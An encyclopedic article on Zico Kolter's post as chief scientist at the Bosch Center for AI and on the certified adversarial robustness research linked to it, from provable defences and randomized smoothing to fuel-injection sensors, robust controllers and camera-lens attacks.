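# Zico Kolter as chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch Center for AI

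## What was Kolter's post at Bosch, and why did Bosch want robust AI?

Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. According to the biography OpenAI (2024) published when he joined its board, he earned a doctorate at Stanford University in 2010, spent two years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then moved to Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), where he now heads the Machine Learning Department. In June 2018 he also became chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI), part of the German engineering company Bosch. Much of his research is on robustness, which is whether a model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly, either by accident or because someone altered it to make the model fail.

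### BCAI and the terms of 2018

Bosch makes car parts, factory equipment, power tools, household appliances and heating systems. It set up BCAI on 1 January 2017 and planned to invest about 300 million euros in it by 2021, according to Bosch's factsheet *Research on artificial intelligence*. The centre is part of Bosch's research division, and its staff do their own AI research and help the business units use machine learning in products, factories and supply chains. At the time of the factsheet, it had about 150 staff in Renningen in Germany, Bangalore in India, Sunnyvale in California, and Pittsburgh. By 2022 it had more than 260 staff, seven locations and over 185 projects, according to a profile on the website of KONVENS, a German conference on language technology.

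Pittsburgh was BCAI's fourth site. Bosch and CMU announced it on 27 June 2018 in *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018), which the university published. Bosch planned to build a team of up to 20 AI experts in the city by the end of 2019. It also promised more than $8 million to sponsor research at CMU through 2023, or roughly $1.5 million a year. That is a lot for a university group but very little compared with BCAI's total budget.

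Kolter would direct the sponsored projects at CMU and contribute to Bosch's research worldwide as "a principal member of the BCAI", while continuing to teach and do research on the CMU faculty. In a biography for L4DC, a conference on machine learning and control, he wrote that he held the Bosch post "in addition to my full-time role at CMU" and that BCAI funded much of his group's work.

In the local press, Aaron Aupperlee's *Bosch launches AI center at CMU, invests $8M in university research* placed the new centre at the university, but according to the announcement, the team was in Bosch's own Pittsburgh Technology Center. Bosch had been in the city since 1999, and about 100 of its people already worked in the Strip District. Kolter was one of several CMU professors taking company posts that summer. Facebook had just hired two of the university's robotics professors part-time, and Manuela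 Veloso was leaving to run AI research at JPMorgan.

All of these terms were plans, and it is hard to tell how fully Bosch carried them out. The headcounts above cover BCAI worldwide, so they don't show whether the Pittsburgh team ever reached 20. The lab did open and run. Wan-Yi Lin, one of its senior research scientists, worked on training image-recognition models to resist deliberate tampering, according to BCAI's profile of Lin. In March 2022, Carnegie Mellon University's *A Deeper Commitment to Carnegie Bosch Institute* described Christopher Martin, who managed Bosch's research centre in Pittsburgh, as also guiding BCAI's operations there. It also announced a further $3 million from Bosch, which went to the Carnegie Bosch Institute, a joint body dating from 1990, and is separate from the $8 million. Bosch had by then repeated its arrangement with Kolter by taking on another CMU professor,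 Anthony Rowe, as chief scientist for spatial computing in 2021.

The best evidence for the years after 2023 is Bosch's job adverts. In the undated *AI Research Scientist*, Bosch described its AI research in Pittsburgh as centred on large models that handle several kinds of data, AI agents, sensing and driver assistance, and still listed "robust AI systems" among the areas of application. A later advert, *Research Scientist*, which survives as a copy on a job board, was for a "Cyber-Physical AI and Reasoning group" at Bosch Research Pittsburgh. It includes staff figures for the end of 2024, so it dates from 2025 or later. Neither advert mentions BCAI. Bosch's AI research in Pittsburgh has evidently outlasted the 2018 agreement, though perhaps under another name. It is unclear whether Bosch renewed its funding for CMU when the commitment ran out.

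### From "chief scientist" to "chief expert"

Bosch's own version of the announcement gave Kolter's title as both "chief scientist of AI" and "chief scientist in AI". BCAI's staff page, *Zico Kolter*, used "Chief Scientist of AI Research", which became the usual form. The University of Notre Dame's *Meet the Speaker* still used that title in the present tense for a 2024 lecture series. Carnegie Mellon University also used it in June 2024, when it named Kolter head of department, but only in a list of industry roles he had held over the years.

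Then, on 8 August 2024, OpenAI introduced its new director as "currently" serving as "Chief Expert at Bosch". Kolter probably didn't change jobs that summer, although the biographies, read in order, suggest that he did. BCAI's page *Academic Collaborations* called him "Senior Chief Expert in Robust Deep Learning and Scientific Lead for BCAI Research" and listed him as an associate professor. He held that rank only until June 2024, by the dates in Qualcomm (2025), the chip company's notice of his appointment to its board. The latest event on the BCAI page is from March 2022. Unless BCAI updated his Bosch title but not his university rank, it was already using an expert title while other biographies still had "chief scientist".

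Bosch has also given the title "Chief Expert" to other people. Frank Hutter, a professor at Freiburg, advised BCAI as Chief Expert for AutoML (the automatic design of machine-learning systems), and Bosch's research arm in Asia has advertised for a *Chief Expert on eMobility*. The most likely reading is that "chief expert" was Kolter's grade at Bosch and "chief scientist" described his role, but neither Bosch nor Kolter explained the difference in any of these texts.

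The newer title was still in use in 2025, by SCAI (2025), an AI conference in Singapore, in April and by the software company Datadog in its speaker biography. Neither is strong evidence that Kolter still held the title then, because SCAI reused OpenAI's wording and Datadog's text matches the biography on Kolter's own website almost word for word.

The first sign that Kolter's post at Bosch had ended is Qualcomm's notice of September 2025, which said that he "has served as Chief Expert at Robert Bosch". That wording could also describe a current post, but the same sentence lists a post at the software firm C3.ai that OpenAI had already listed as a former one. Qualcomm's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders from 22 January, is clearer and says that Kolter "previously served" at Bosch. It also changes his title at Gray Swan AI, a security company he co-founded,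 from chief technical advisor to chief scientist, which suggests that Qualcomm had revised the biography and added "previously" deliberately. Kolter's website biography has the Bosch post in the present tense, but it also has the older Gray Swan title and is probably out of date. The post had therefore ended by January 2026, and perhaps by the previous September. Qualcomm gave neither a date nor a reason.

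### Why a maker of car parts wanted robust models

Bosch wanted robust AI because it planned to use AI across its products. Volkmar Denner, then its chief executive, set the aim that by 2025 every Bosch product should either contain AI or be developed or manufactured with it. BCAI's *About Us* presents that aim alongside another of his remarks: "Our goal is that people should trust our AI-based products." In the 2018 announcement, Christoph Peylo, then global head of BCAI, called CMU an important pillar of the centre's mission "to develop safe, robust and secure AI for Bosch products and services". BCAI has used nearly the same adjectives, plus "explainable", to describe its research in general, and has applied them to connected and autonomous technology in all of Bosch's business sectors.

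Peylo and Denner were making announcements, and neither pointed to a Bosch product that had failed because it lacked robustness or put a figure on the risk. But their reasoning is easy to infer from the three uses BCAI listed for its work with CMU, which were automated driving, optical inspection (cameras that look for faults in parts) and manufacturing. A driving system that misreads a camera image may brake for nothing or fail to brake, and an inspection camera that passes a cracked part sends it on to a customer. A supplier also has little control over what happens to its devices during years of use, in dirt and bad light and with ageing sensors.

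Bosch had two reasons to hire a specialist in deliberate attacks, even though most of these problems are accidental and hardly anyone is going to tamper with the pixels of a factory camera. First, products with an internet connection do have attackers, which is presumably why Peylo mentioned security as well as safety. Second, a model that withstands the most damaging change an attacker could choose within some limit also withstands every accidental change within that limit. An engineer who can show that a model withstands the worst change doesn't have to guess which accidents will happen. The guarantee doesn't extend beyond the limit, though, and dirt on a lens may alter an image in ways the attack researchers never included.

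### Attacks, defences and proofs

A car may use a camera and a neural network to read speed-limit signs. The network turns the brightness of each pixel in the camera's picture into a score for every sign it has learned, and the sign with the highest score is its answer. Somebody who can alter the picture before it reaches the network could work out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the score for "80" relative to "30". Each change has a tiny effect, but thousands of them pushing the same way can switch the answer from 30 to 80 without a person noticing any difference in the picture. The altered picture is an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong.

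Researchers must define "slightly" before they can defend against slight changes to a picture. The *perturbation set* is the set of changes that a defence must withstand. A common choice allows every pixel to shift by up to a fixed amount, which researchers write as ε (epsilon). Even a tiny ε permits too many versions of a picture to test them all. If each pixel can shift up or down by at most two brightness steps, it can take five values, and for a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of permitted versions has nearly 7,000 digits.

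One way round this is to search for altered pictures that fool the model. Engineers attack their own model with the best methods they have, train it on the pictures that fool it, and repeat until most attacks fail. The result is called an *empirical defence*. Withstanding these attacks is some evidence that the model is robust, but a better search may still find a picture that fools it, and researchers have broken many published defences this way.

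The other way is to prove that no such picture exists. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no change in the perturbation set can alter the model's answer or, where the model estimates a quantity, move its output by more than a stated amount. For the speed-limit sign, the calculation follows the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network at once. It gives a lower bound on the score for "30" and an upper bound on the score for every other sign. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, no attack within the limit can change the answer, including attacks that haven't been invented yet.

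The lower and upper bounds are conservative, so a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists. For an ordinarily trained network, they tend to be too loose to prove anything. A *provable defence* (or certified defence) is therefore a training method that adjusts the network until the bounds are tight enough to yield certificates.

A certificate applies to one picture at a time and covers only the perturbation set. A sticker on the sign or low sun in the lens falls outside that set because it changes some pixels by far more than two steps. Kolter included this restriction on the BCAI staff page when he described his group's classifiers as "provably robust to (certain classes of) adversarial attacks". A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the network's answer is right. If the network misreads the untouched sign, a certificate can show only that it will keep misreading it in the same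 way.

The university cited this line of work as recent when it announced the post, so Bosch was hiring someone who already had a method. But the bounds took so much computing that the method was practical only for networks far smaller than the ones people used for real images. Kolter and colleagues at CMU and Bosch addressed this problem in a 2018 paper on scaling provable defences.

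## How did the CMU and Bosch team make provable defences work on larger networks?

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) trained certifiable networks more than ten times as large as any previous ones. Eric Wong worked at CMU, Jan Hendrik Metzen and Frank Schmidt worked at BCAI in Renningen, and Kolter listed both institutions. They posted the paper in May 2018, a month before Bosch announced Kolter's post. It extends a method that Wong and Kolter published in 2017, in a paper that Schmidt had commented on in draft.

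### The 2017 method

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) worked with the *margin*, the score of the right answer minus the score of a rival answer. A picture is certified when its margin over every rival provably stays above zero.

A network alternates between two kinds of step. The first multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, which is easy to bound. The second is the ReLU, a common operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLUs are harder to handle because each one whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases that an exact check may have to consider, and a network has thousands of them.

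Wong and Kolter replaced each ReLU's bend with straight lines. The ReLU's input lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If both limits are positive, the ReLU leaves the input unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU's graph lies between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. The calculation uses the line that is worse for the margin, which is the upper line if a larger output would shrink the margin and the lower line if a larger output would increase it.

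With straight lines in place of the bends, one backward pass through the network gives the bound. The pass closely resembles backpropagation, the calculation that ordinary training uses to work out how each weight affects the error. It starts at the margin and works back towards the picture, multiplying by the weights at each ordinary layer and by 0, 1 or u/(u − l) at each ReLU. The result is a list ν (nu) with one number per pixel, which is how fast the straightened margin changes as that pixel changes. An attacker's best move is to shift every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. In simplified notation, the bound is therefore

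margin ≥ νᵀx + d − ε‖ν‖₁

where x is the unaltered picture and d collects the constants, including the offsets of the lines. The last term contains the *ℓ1 norm* of ν, which is the sum of its entries with their minus signs dropped.

The same calculation gives the limits l and u, one layer at a time. The first layer's limits follow directly from the permitted pixel values. Each layer's limits determine its lines, which give the limits for the next layer.

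Wong and Kolter then trained the network to lower the error it would make on the training pictures if every margin were as bad as its bound allowed. Ordinary training lowers only the network's actual error on those pictures. They tested the result on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network's *provable robust error*, the share of test pictures it got wrong or couldn't certify, was 5.8%. Its *standard error*, the share of unaltered test pictures it got wrong, was 1.8%. The same network with ordinary training had a standard error of 1.1%, but it had no certificates, and a well-known attack raised its error to 82%.

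The training took about five hours on one graphics card for a network with only two small convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Wong and Kolter estimated that this required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Two small examples

If an attacker can set a single input x anywhere from −1 to 1, and the margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), only one of the two ReLUs can be above zero at a time. Together they subtract at most 1, so the true minimum margin is 0.5. A cruder method bounds each ReLU separately. Since each can reach 1, the method treats both as if they could do so at once, and its lower bound is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to certify robustness.

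The straight lines give a tighter bound. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the slope is 1/2. The upper line is (x + 1)/2 for the first ReLU and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Because both ReLUs depend on the same x, the x terms cancel and the lines always add up to 1. The bound is therefore 0.5, the same as the true minimum.

They can also fail to certify a safe input. Suppose the margin is 0.25 + ReLU(x) for the same range of x. A ReLU is never negative, so the true minimum is 0.25 and the input is safe. But a larger output now increases the margin, so the calculation uses the lower line, x/2, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1. The resulting bound is −0.25, so the input isn't certified. The crude method would have certified it, and so would a flat lower line. Wong and Kolter's formula allows the lower line to have any slope from 0 to 1, but they fixed it at u/(u − l), mainly because that kept the backward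 pass simple.

### Dual layers, random projections and cascades

The 2017 derivation applied to networks in which each layer feeds only the next. By then, many image networks were residual networks, or ResNets, which have *skip connections* that carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in further on. Wong and colleagues therefore split the derivation into pieces, one for each type of layer. Each piece, which they called a *dual layer*, has a rule for passing ν backwards and a term to add to the bound. For a layer of weights the rule is exact, and for a ReLU it is the straight-line rule. A skip connection becomes one running in the opposite direction. Software can then assemble the bound for a whole network from its parts, much as it already assembles derivatives for training.

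The loosest pieces of the bound limit how tight it can be. Wong and colleagues found, for example, that batch normalisation (a common step that rescales the values inside a network) could speed up training but loosened the bound, because it moves the inputs of ReLUs towards zero, where the straight lines fit worst.

The bigger obstacle was the amount of computation. One backward pass for one margin is quick, but the limits l and u require a separate ν for every ReLU in the network, and each ν has an entry for every pixel. There are similar terms for the ReLUs in earlier layers. In the worst case, doubling the size of the network quadruples the computation.

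Wong and colleagues avoided this by estimating the ℓ1 norms with random numbers. The numbers come from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If each entry of ν is multiplied by its own Cauchy number and the products are added up, the total is random, but its typical size is the ℓ1 norm. For ν = (3, −4), half of all such totals are larger than 7 in absolute value and half are smaller, and 7 is 3 + 4. Repeating the draw r times and taking the median gives the estimate

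‖ν‖₁ ≈ median(|νᵀR|)

where R is a table of Cauchy numbers with r columns. The software never has to write out each ν. It sends the r random columns through the network instead, and this yields νᵀR for a whole layer at once. A variant of the trick estimates the terms for earlier ReLUs. With r fixed (the team mostly used 50), the cost grows in proportion to the size of the network.

In a test on a single layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units (the intermediate values inside a network). The random version handled 4.2 million in under a second. On MNIST, ten random columns were enough to match the test error of exact training, and a pass through the training data took less than a minute.

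However, an estimate can be too low, and a bound that relies on it is then too optimistic to prove anything. The random numbers are therefore used for training. A certificate at test time still requires the exact bounds, which are feasible to compute because testing doesn't have to store everything that a weight update needs.

The remaining problem was that training on the bound leaves much of a network unused. The term ε‖ν‖₁ penalises sensitivity to any pixel, including useful sensitivity, and Wong and colleagues found that it often pushed many weights to exactly zero. To compensate, they used a *cascade*, a series of networks trained one after another. The first trains on all the pictures, and each later network trains only on those that none of the earlier ones could certify. A new picture passes through the networks in the same order until one certifies its own answer.

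### Results on digits and small photographs

The team tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. For CIFAR-10, an ε of 2/255 lets every colour value shift by up to two brightness steps. The table gives the provable robust error, with the standard error in brackets.

| Data and ε | Earlier best | Best single network | Best cascade |
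|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.8% | 3.7% (1.1%) | 3.1% (3.1%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | not given | 43.1% (14.9%) | 33.6% (33.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80% | 46.1% (31.7%) | 36.4% (35.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | not given | 78.2% (71.3%) | 71.0% (70.8%) |

The fall from 80% to 46.1% is the most impressive result. Wong and colleagues had made it possible to train larger networks on the bound, but the extra size contributed less to this fall than the paper's title suggests. The smallest CIFAR-10 network, with about 215,000 weights, already reached 52.8%. One with eleven times as many weights reached 46.6%, and the still larger ResNet gained only another half a point. At 8/255, the middle network did worse than the smallest. On MNIST, the team also retrained the small 2017 network with exact bounds and got 4.5% instead of 5.8%, so some of the improvement there must have come from better training settings.

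Cascades lowered the provable error in every case, but at 2/255 the standard error, measured on unaltered pictures, rose from 31.7% with a single network to 35.9% with a cascade.

An attack within ε might cause more errors in a cascade than the reported robust error, although Wong and colleagues presented all their robust errors as upper limits for such attacks. Each certificate covers one network, but an attacker can also affect which network gives the answer. Suppose the first network can't certify a picture and the second certifies it as a cat. The attacker may be able to shift the picture, within ε, to a version that the first network certifies as a dog. The cascade then answers "dog", even though the second network's certificate is valid. The 36.4% is therefore the share of unaltered pictures for which the cascade has no correct certified answer, rather than an upper limit on errors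 under attack. The single-network figures don't have this problem.

The results were too poor to use at 8/255, the size of change researchers usually allowed when testing empirical defences. The best cascade got 71% of unaltered pictures wrong, while random guessing would get 90% wrong. Wong and colleagues compared their 71% provable error with 53% for the best empirical defence under the attacks then known.

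They acknowledged two limits. In a footnote they admitted "the irony of a paper with 'scaling' in the title" that stopped at CIFAR-10. ImageNet, the usual test for serious image recognition, remained out of reach because it has a thousand categories and far larger pictures. The ResNet already needed 28 minutes for each of its 60 passes through CIFAR-10, or more than a day in all. The proofs also covered only *norm-bounded* changes, those whose total size stays under a fixed number. In 2017, Wong and Kolter had given examples of attacks outside any such limit, including specially made glasses that fooled face recognition and simple rotations of a picture.

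### Randomized smoothing

Kolter's next method for large networks, randomized smoothing, did not require bounding the network. Two other groups had already published the idea, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Kolter again listed BCAI as an affiliation, and a BCAI grant supported Jeremy Cohen.

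The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, asks an ordinary network to classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture is drowned out by the noise, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the winning answer gets a share of at least p_A and every other answer gets at most p_B, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

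can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a winner on 90% and a runner-up on 10%, R is about 0.64. Nothing in the formula depends on what is inside the network, so the network can be as large as anyone likes.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the right answer for 49% of test pictures against changes of size up to 0.5, with 67% right on unaltered pictures. Smoothing measures changes by the *ℓ2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The 2018 method used a different measure, so smoothing isn't a straight replacement for it. A change of size 0.5 could move 1,000 pixel values by four brightness steps each, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by only a third of a step. The guarantee is also statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of each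 certificate being wrong. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds to compute.

Cohen and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using the ℓ2 norm for both. With the same small ResNet, smoothing certified more pictures than the 2018 method for all but the smallest changes. They attributed the difference to the wasted weights that Wong and colleagues had themselves described.

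Smoothing improved quickly on ImageNet. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) put a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier, so its owner could add certificates without retraining it. Carlini, Tramer and colleagues (2022) removed the noise with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at the same size of 0.5. Kolter co-authored both papers.

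Metzen also worked with Kolter on this line of research. One weakness of the approach is that the classifier is often unsure about pictures after noise removal. *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, a 2022 workshop paper by Sheikholeslami, Wan-Yi Lin of BCAI's Pittsburgh lab and colleagues, addressed this by adding a "rejector" that lets the system decline to answer.

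Kolter had already tried refusals with the older kind of bound. In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter trained a network that could either classify a picture or flag it as a possible attack. Its provable robust error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 63.6%, compared with 78.2% for the best single network of 2018. The comparison favours the newer network, because flagging an attack counts as a success. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, again including Kolter, extended the idea to several kinds of refusal in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2023).

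### Certified training since 2018

One of the first changes was to replace the fixed slope that failed in the second small example. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Kolter co-wrote, searched for the best slope of the lower line at each ReLU. If the bound still failed, the program split the problem in two, with one ReLU's input positive in one half and negative in the other. That ReLU is exactly straight in each half, so the bounds improve with every split. Huan Zhang, one of the lead authors, was at CMU with funding from BCAI.

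This made it possible to certify networks that had not been trained to be certifiable. On one MNIST network with only an empirical defence, a simpler straight-line method certified 1% of 200 test pictures, while the new one certified 70.5%. No method could have exceeded 76.5%, because the network misclassified the rest, either with or without an attack. Wang and colleagues conceded that their method, like its competitors, was still limited to models "far from the ImageNet scale".

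For training, the best comparison is with *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), which retrained the leading methods under equal conditions. The table shows its lowest provable robust errors alongside those of the best single networks of 2018, with the standard errors in brackets.

| Data and ε | Wong and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.7% (1.1%) | 1.5% (0.8%) |
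| MNIST, 0.3 | 43.1% (14.9%) | 6.1% (1.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.1% (31.7%) | 35.6% (21.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% (71.3%) | 64.6% (45.7%) |

Some of this progress comes from better verification, since Mao and colleagues used a stronger verifier and allowed it up to 1,000 seconds per image. The 2018 networks might score better if they were verified the same way. But standard error, which the verifier doesn't affect, also fell a lot.

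Surprisingly, the most effective training methods now use the crude approach from the first small example, which bounds each ReLU separately. Mao and colleagues placed the 2018 method among those with more precise bounds that often train worse. They cited earlier research which found that tighter bounds give the training objective sudden jumps and make it hard to minimise. Presumably a network trained on crude bounds also learns to avoid the arrangements on which they fail, such as two ReLUs whose effects oppose each other. The leading methods combine crude bounds with ordinary attacks, so they no longer minimise a true bound. They leave the proof to the verifier after training, as Wong and colleagues did when they trained on estimates.

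Certification still reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, the best certified network in the comparison got 54% of unaltered pictures right, while the best empirical defence got 79% right and also resisted actual attacks better. But the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten pictures for the empirical defence within the time limit. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 28%, even though ε was only 1/255.

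Neural network verifiers are compared in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN, a tool built on the 2021 method, won the 2025 round, as it had in 2021 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). By then Zhang was leading the tool's team from the University of Illinois, and the team's listed institutions did not include CMU or Bosch. Kaulen and colleagues still called the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

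## Did the research carry over to engines, cameras and driving sensors?

Some of the models a car needs are tiny compared with image networks, and the 2018 method was already good enough for them. Kolter and a group of Bosch engineers showed this in 2020 with a model for engines.

### Fuel injection

A *virtual sensor* is a model that estimates a quantity from the readings of other sensors. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes one that estimates how much fuel an engine has just injected. Its inputs were a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. The network had to be small enough for an engine controller, so it had only one layer of 32 ReLUs. The team trained it on 20,000 data points and tested it on 1,000 more.

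The perturbation set allowed readings from the first sensor to be off by up to 1% and readings from the second by up to 0.1%. Wong and colleagues based these limits on the noise in the real measurements. They accepted that a fuel sensor may never face an attacker, but they wanted the proof as a performance specification, a statement of how wrong the sensor can be when its inputs are noisy.

In an image classifier, the bound applies to the margin between two answers. This network has a single output, so the calculation runs twice, and gives a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on the estimate. The true amount of fuel, y, is known for the training and test data. The worst possible error is therefore the distance from y to whichever limit is further away, and training minimises its square:

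max((ℓ − y)², (u − y)²)

Suppose the true amount is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limits are 0.46 and 0.56. Then no allowed noise can make the estimate wrong by more than 0.06, or 12% of the true amount. The guaranteed maximum in the table below is the average of these percentages over the test data. The other columns give the mean relative error the team measured.

| Training | Clean readings | Random noise | Attack | Guaranteed maximum |
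|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| Standard, with noisy examples | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% |
| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% |
| Robust for large injections only | 6.5% | 8.2% | 34.3% | 35.6% |

Robust training cut the guaranteed maximum from 45.6% to 16.5%. The guarantee is very tight, since an actual attack reached 16.4%. These maximums come from an exact solver, which took 15 to 20 minutes for the whole test set and would be far too slow for a large image network. But the fast bound from 2018 was nearly as good for the robust network, at 16.8%.

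The robust network had a higher error than the standard one both on clean readings (10.8% against 6.6%) and under random noise (10.9% against 8.8%). The standard network is therefore the better choice for an engineer who expects only random noise. The robust one is better if the errors in the readings happen to combine in a harmful way, as they might when a sensor develops a fault. Wong and colleagues tested random noise and deliberate attacks but no realistic faults, so it is hard to say how often a fault would produce such errors.

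The 16.5% is also an average. The guaranteed maximum was 34.5% for the smallest fifth of the fuel range and about 9% for the largest fifth. Each certificate also applies to only one test point. A controller on the road could calculate ℓ and u for new readings, but it couldn't calculate the error because it wouldn't know y.

Accuracy usually matters more for large injections, so the team trained another version to minimise the ordinary error on all the data and the worst-case error only on injections above 0.6 of the maximum. This brought the clean error back down to 6.5%. For the large injections, the clean error was 3% and the guaranteed maximum was 10.7%, compared with 17.8% for the standard network. But the guaranteed maximum over the whole range was 35.6%, and for the smallest fifth it was 107%, so the estimate could be wrong by more than the amount of fuel injected.

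### Controllers that stay stable

Unlike a virtual sensor, which only estimates something, a controller changes what a machine does, and a series of small mistakes can make the machine unstable. Engineers have long used mathematical methods called robust control to design controllers that stay stable under any disturbance up to a stated size. But these controllers are usually very simple and perform poorly in ordinary conditions. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) combined robust control with neural networks in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*. Kolter was a co-author and gave BCAI as one of his affiliations.

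The guarantee relies on a function that works like a measure of energy:

V(x) = xᵀPx

Here x describes how far the machine is from its target state, and P is a table of numbers. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling fast enough, the machine must return to the target. Robust control supplies P and a simple controller that makes V fall under every allowed disturbance.

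Donti and colleagues kept P but used a neural network to choose the actions. At each moment, P determines which actions are safe, meaning that V will fall fast enough even under the worst allowed disturbance. A final layer replaces any unsafe action from the network with the nearest safe one. If forces of up to 3 newtons are safe and the network outputs 5, the machine applies 3. There is always at least one safe action, because the simple controller's action is safe. The final layer is also in place during training, so the network learns to perform well within the limits. As with randomized smoothing, nobody has to calculate bounds for the network itself.

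The team tested this on five simulated systems and gave each controller a penalty that rose with the system's distance from the target and the effort spent on control. For a quadcopter in ordinary conditions, their better controller, a network with a safety layer, had a penalty of 8.3, compared with 13.8 for the simple robust controller. A similar network without the layer had a penalty of 7.7, but this rose to 138 under the worst disturbances the team could generate, compared with 26.5 for the network with the layer.

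The proof guarantees stability but not good performance. In a simulated small power grid, the new controllers beat the simple one in ordinary conditions, but under the worst disturbances their penalty scores were eight to nine times as high. The guarantee also depends on the limits being right. For the quadcopter, those limits hold only near its balanced position, where simplified equations describe its motion well enough. Donti and colleagues did not test a physical machine.

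### Marks on a camera lens

A simple percentage described the fuel sensor's noise reasonably well, but physical changes to a camera are harder to describe. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) studied whether an attacker could fool an image classifier by putting a mostly transparent sticker on the lens, without changing the software or the objects in view.

A mark on a lens is much too close to be in focus, so a small dot appears in the picture as a large, soft patch of colour that can't add fine detail. The patch stays in the same place wherever the camera points, so it can't follow an object. A successful attack therefore needs one pattern of patches that works on many different views of an object.

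Limits on individual pixels describe such a change badly, because they exclude the large shifts that a mark on a lens produces while permitting fine patterns that no mark could produce. A dark patch that blocks a fifth of the light takes a white pixel from 255 to 204, a change of 51 brightness steps, while the better CIFAR-10 certificates of 2018 allowed two. Smoothing doesn't help much either. If the patch covers a tenth of a white 224 by 224 picture, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 24, and the ImageNet certificates in the previous section covered changes of up to 0.5.

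Raising ε to 51 steps would include the patch but also a vast number of other changes, and the 2018 networks already did badly at eight steps. A more sensible perturbation set would contain only blurred patches, with limits on their size and strength. Li and colleagues described the threat this way, but they used the description for an attack and offered no certificates against it.

The researchers reported similar success rates, 52% and 49.6%, from two different experiments. In five videos filmed with a real camera through stickers with six dots, the classifier gave the particular wrong answer the attackers wanted in an average of 52% of frames. The 49.6% in the abstract comes from ImageNet pictures to which the researchers added ten simulated dots. It applies to only one pair of classes, the object's real class and the attackers' chosen answer, so it isn't an average over ImageNet.

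The 52% figure is therefore the better evidence that the attack works in the physical world. But five videos are a small sample, and the target was a general image classifier rather than a car's software.

Researchers are still studying damage to lenses. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, pointed out that anyone inspecting the camera would notice a sticker, whereas a scratch looks like ordinary wear. In their study, a scratch had no visible effect until a bright light, such as a headlight, produced a streak across the picture. On recorded driving data, the streaks made models that judge distance from a single camera place vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. The team also found large errors with real scratched covers. The scratches were designed to do harm, so manufacturers can't use the results to judge how much accidental wear matters.

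One possible defence is to repair the picture before the car's software detects objects in it. *REVIVE* (2026) describes a system that does this when the lens is blocked or dirty. If confidence in the repaired picture is low, the car is supposed to rely on its other sensors or stop safely.

### When one sensor is wrong

Intact sensors do not always compensate for a corrupted one. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested models that combine three inputs and found that corrupting any one of them could defeat the model. Kolter was again a co-author.

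Their driving test used KITTI, a collection of street recordings. The three inputs were a colour picture, a depth map from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and a second depth map calculated from a pair of camera pictures. The attack could shift every value in one input by up to 16 brightness steps out of 256. The table shows the car detection results as average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a model finds more of the cars and falls when it reports cars that aren't there.

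| Model | No attack | Colour picture attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Best earlier defence | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
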